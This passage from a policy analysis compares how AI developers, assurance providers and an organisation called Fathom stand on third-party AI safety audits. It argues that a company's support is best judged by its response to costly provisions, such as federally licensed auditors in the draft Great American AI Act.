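| Supporter | Position that would serve its interests | Position that would cost it something | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Audits by a firm they choose and pay | Someone else chooses the auditor, and a bad result can stop a release | Anthropic supports stopping releases and suggests pooled funding, but developers would still engage their own evaluators. OpenAI supports the Illinois law, which lets it choose its auditor |
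| Assurance providers | Compulsory audits that few firms are allowed to sell | Re-checks of their work and penalties for missed faults | Desai wants outside reviews of quality |
| Fathom | A law that gives its partners official status | Strict removal of partners that do poor work, and publication of its donors' names | It refuses corporate money, but its funding statement names no donors |

Anthropic loses nothing by proposing a power to block releases until legislators are about to grant it. A better test of a company's support is how it responds when a bill contains a provision that would be expensive for it. It could defend the provision, stay silent while its trade association attacks it, or ask for so many exceptions that the provision no longer applies. The draft Great American AI Act offers such a test, because auditors would judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate,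 and a federal body would license and discipline the auditors. If a developer praised independent audits but opposed those provisions, we would have good reason to doubt its sincerity.

Whether a requirement will work doesn't depend only on its supporters' sincerity, because a sincere supporter can back an audit that misses the main danger, and an auditor who only wants the fee may still find a serious flaw.
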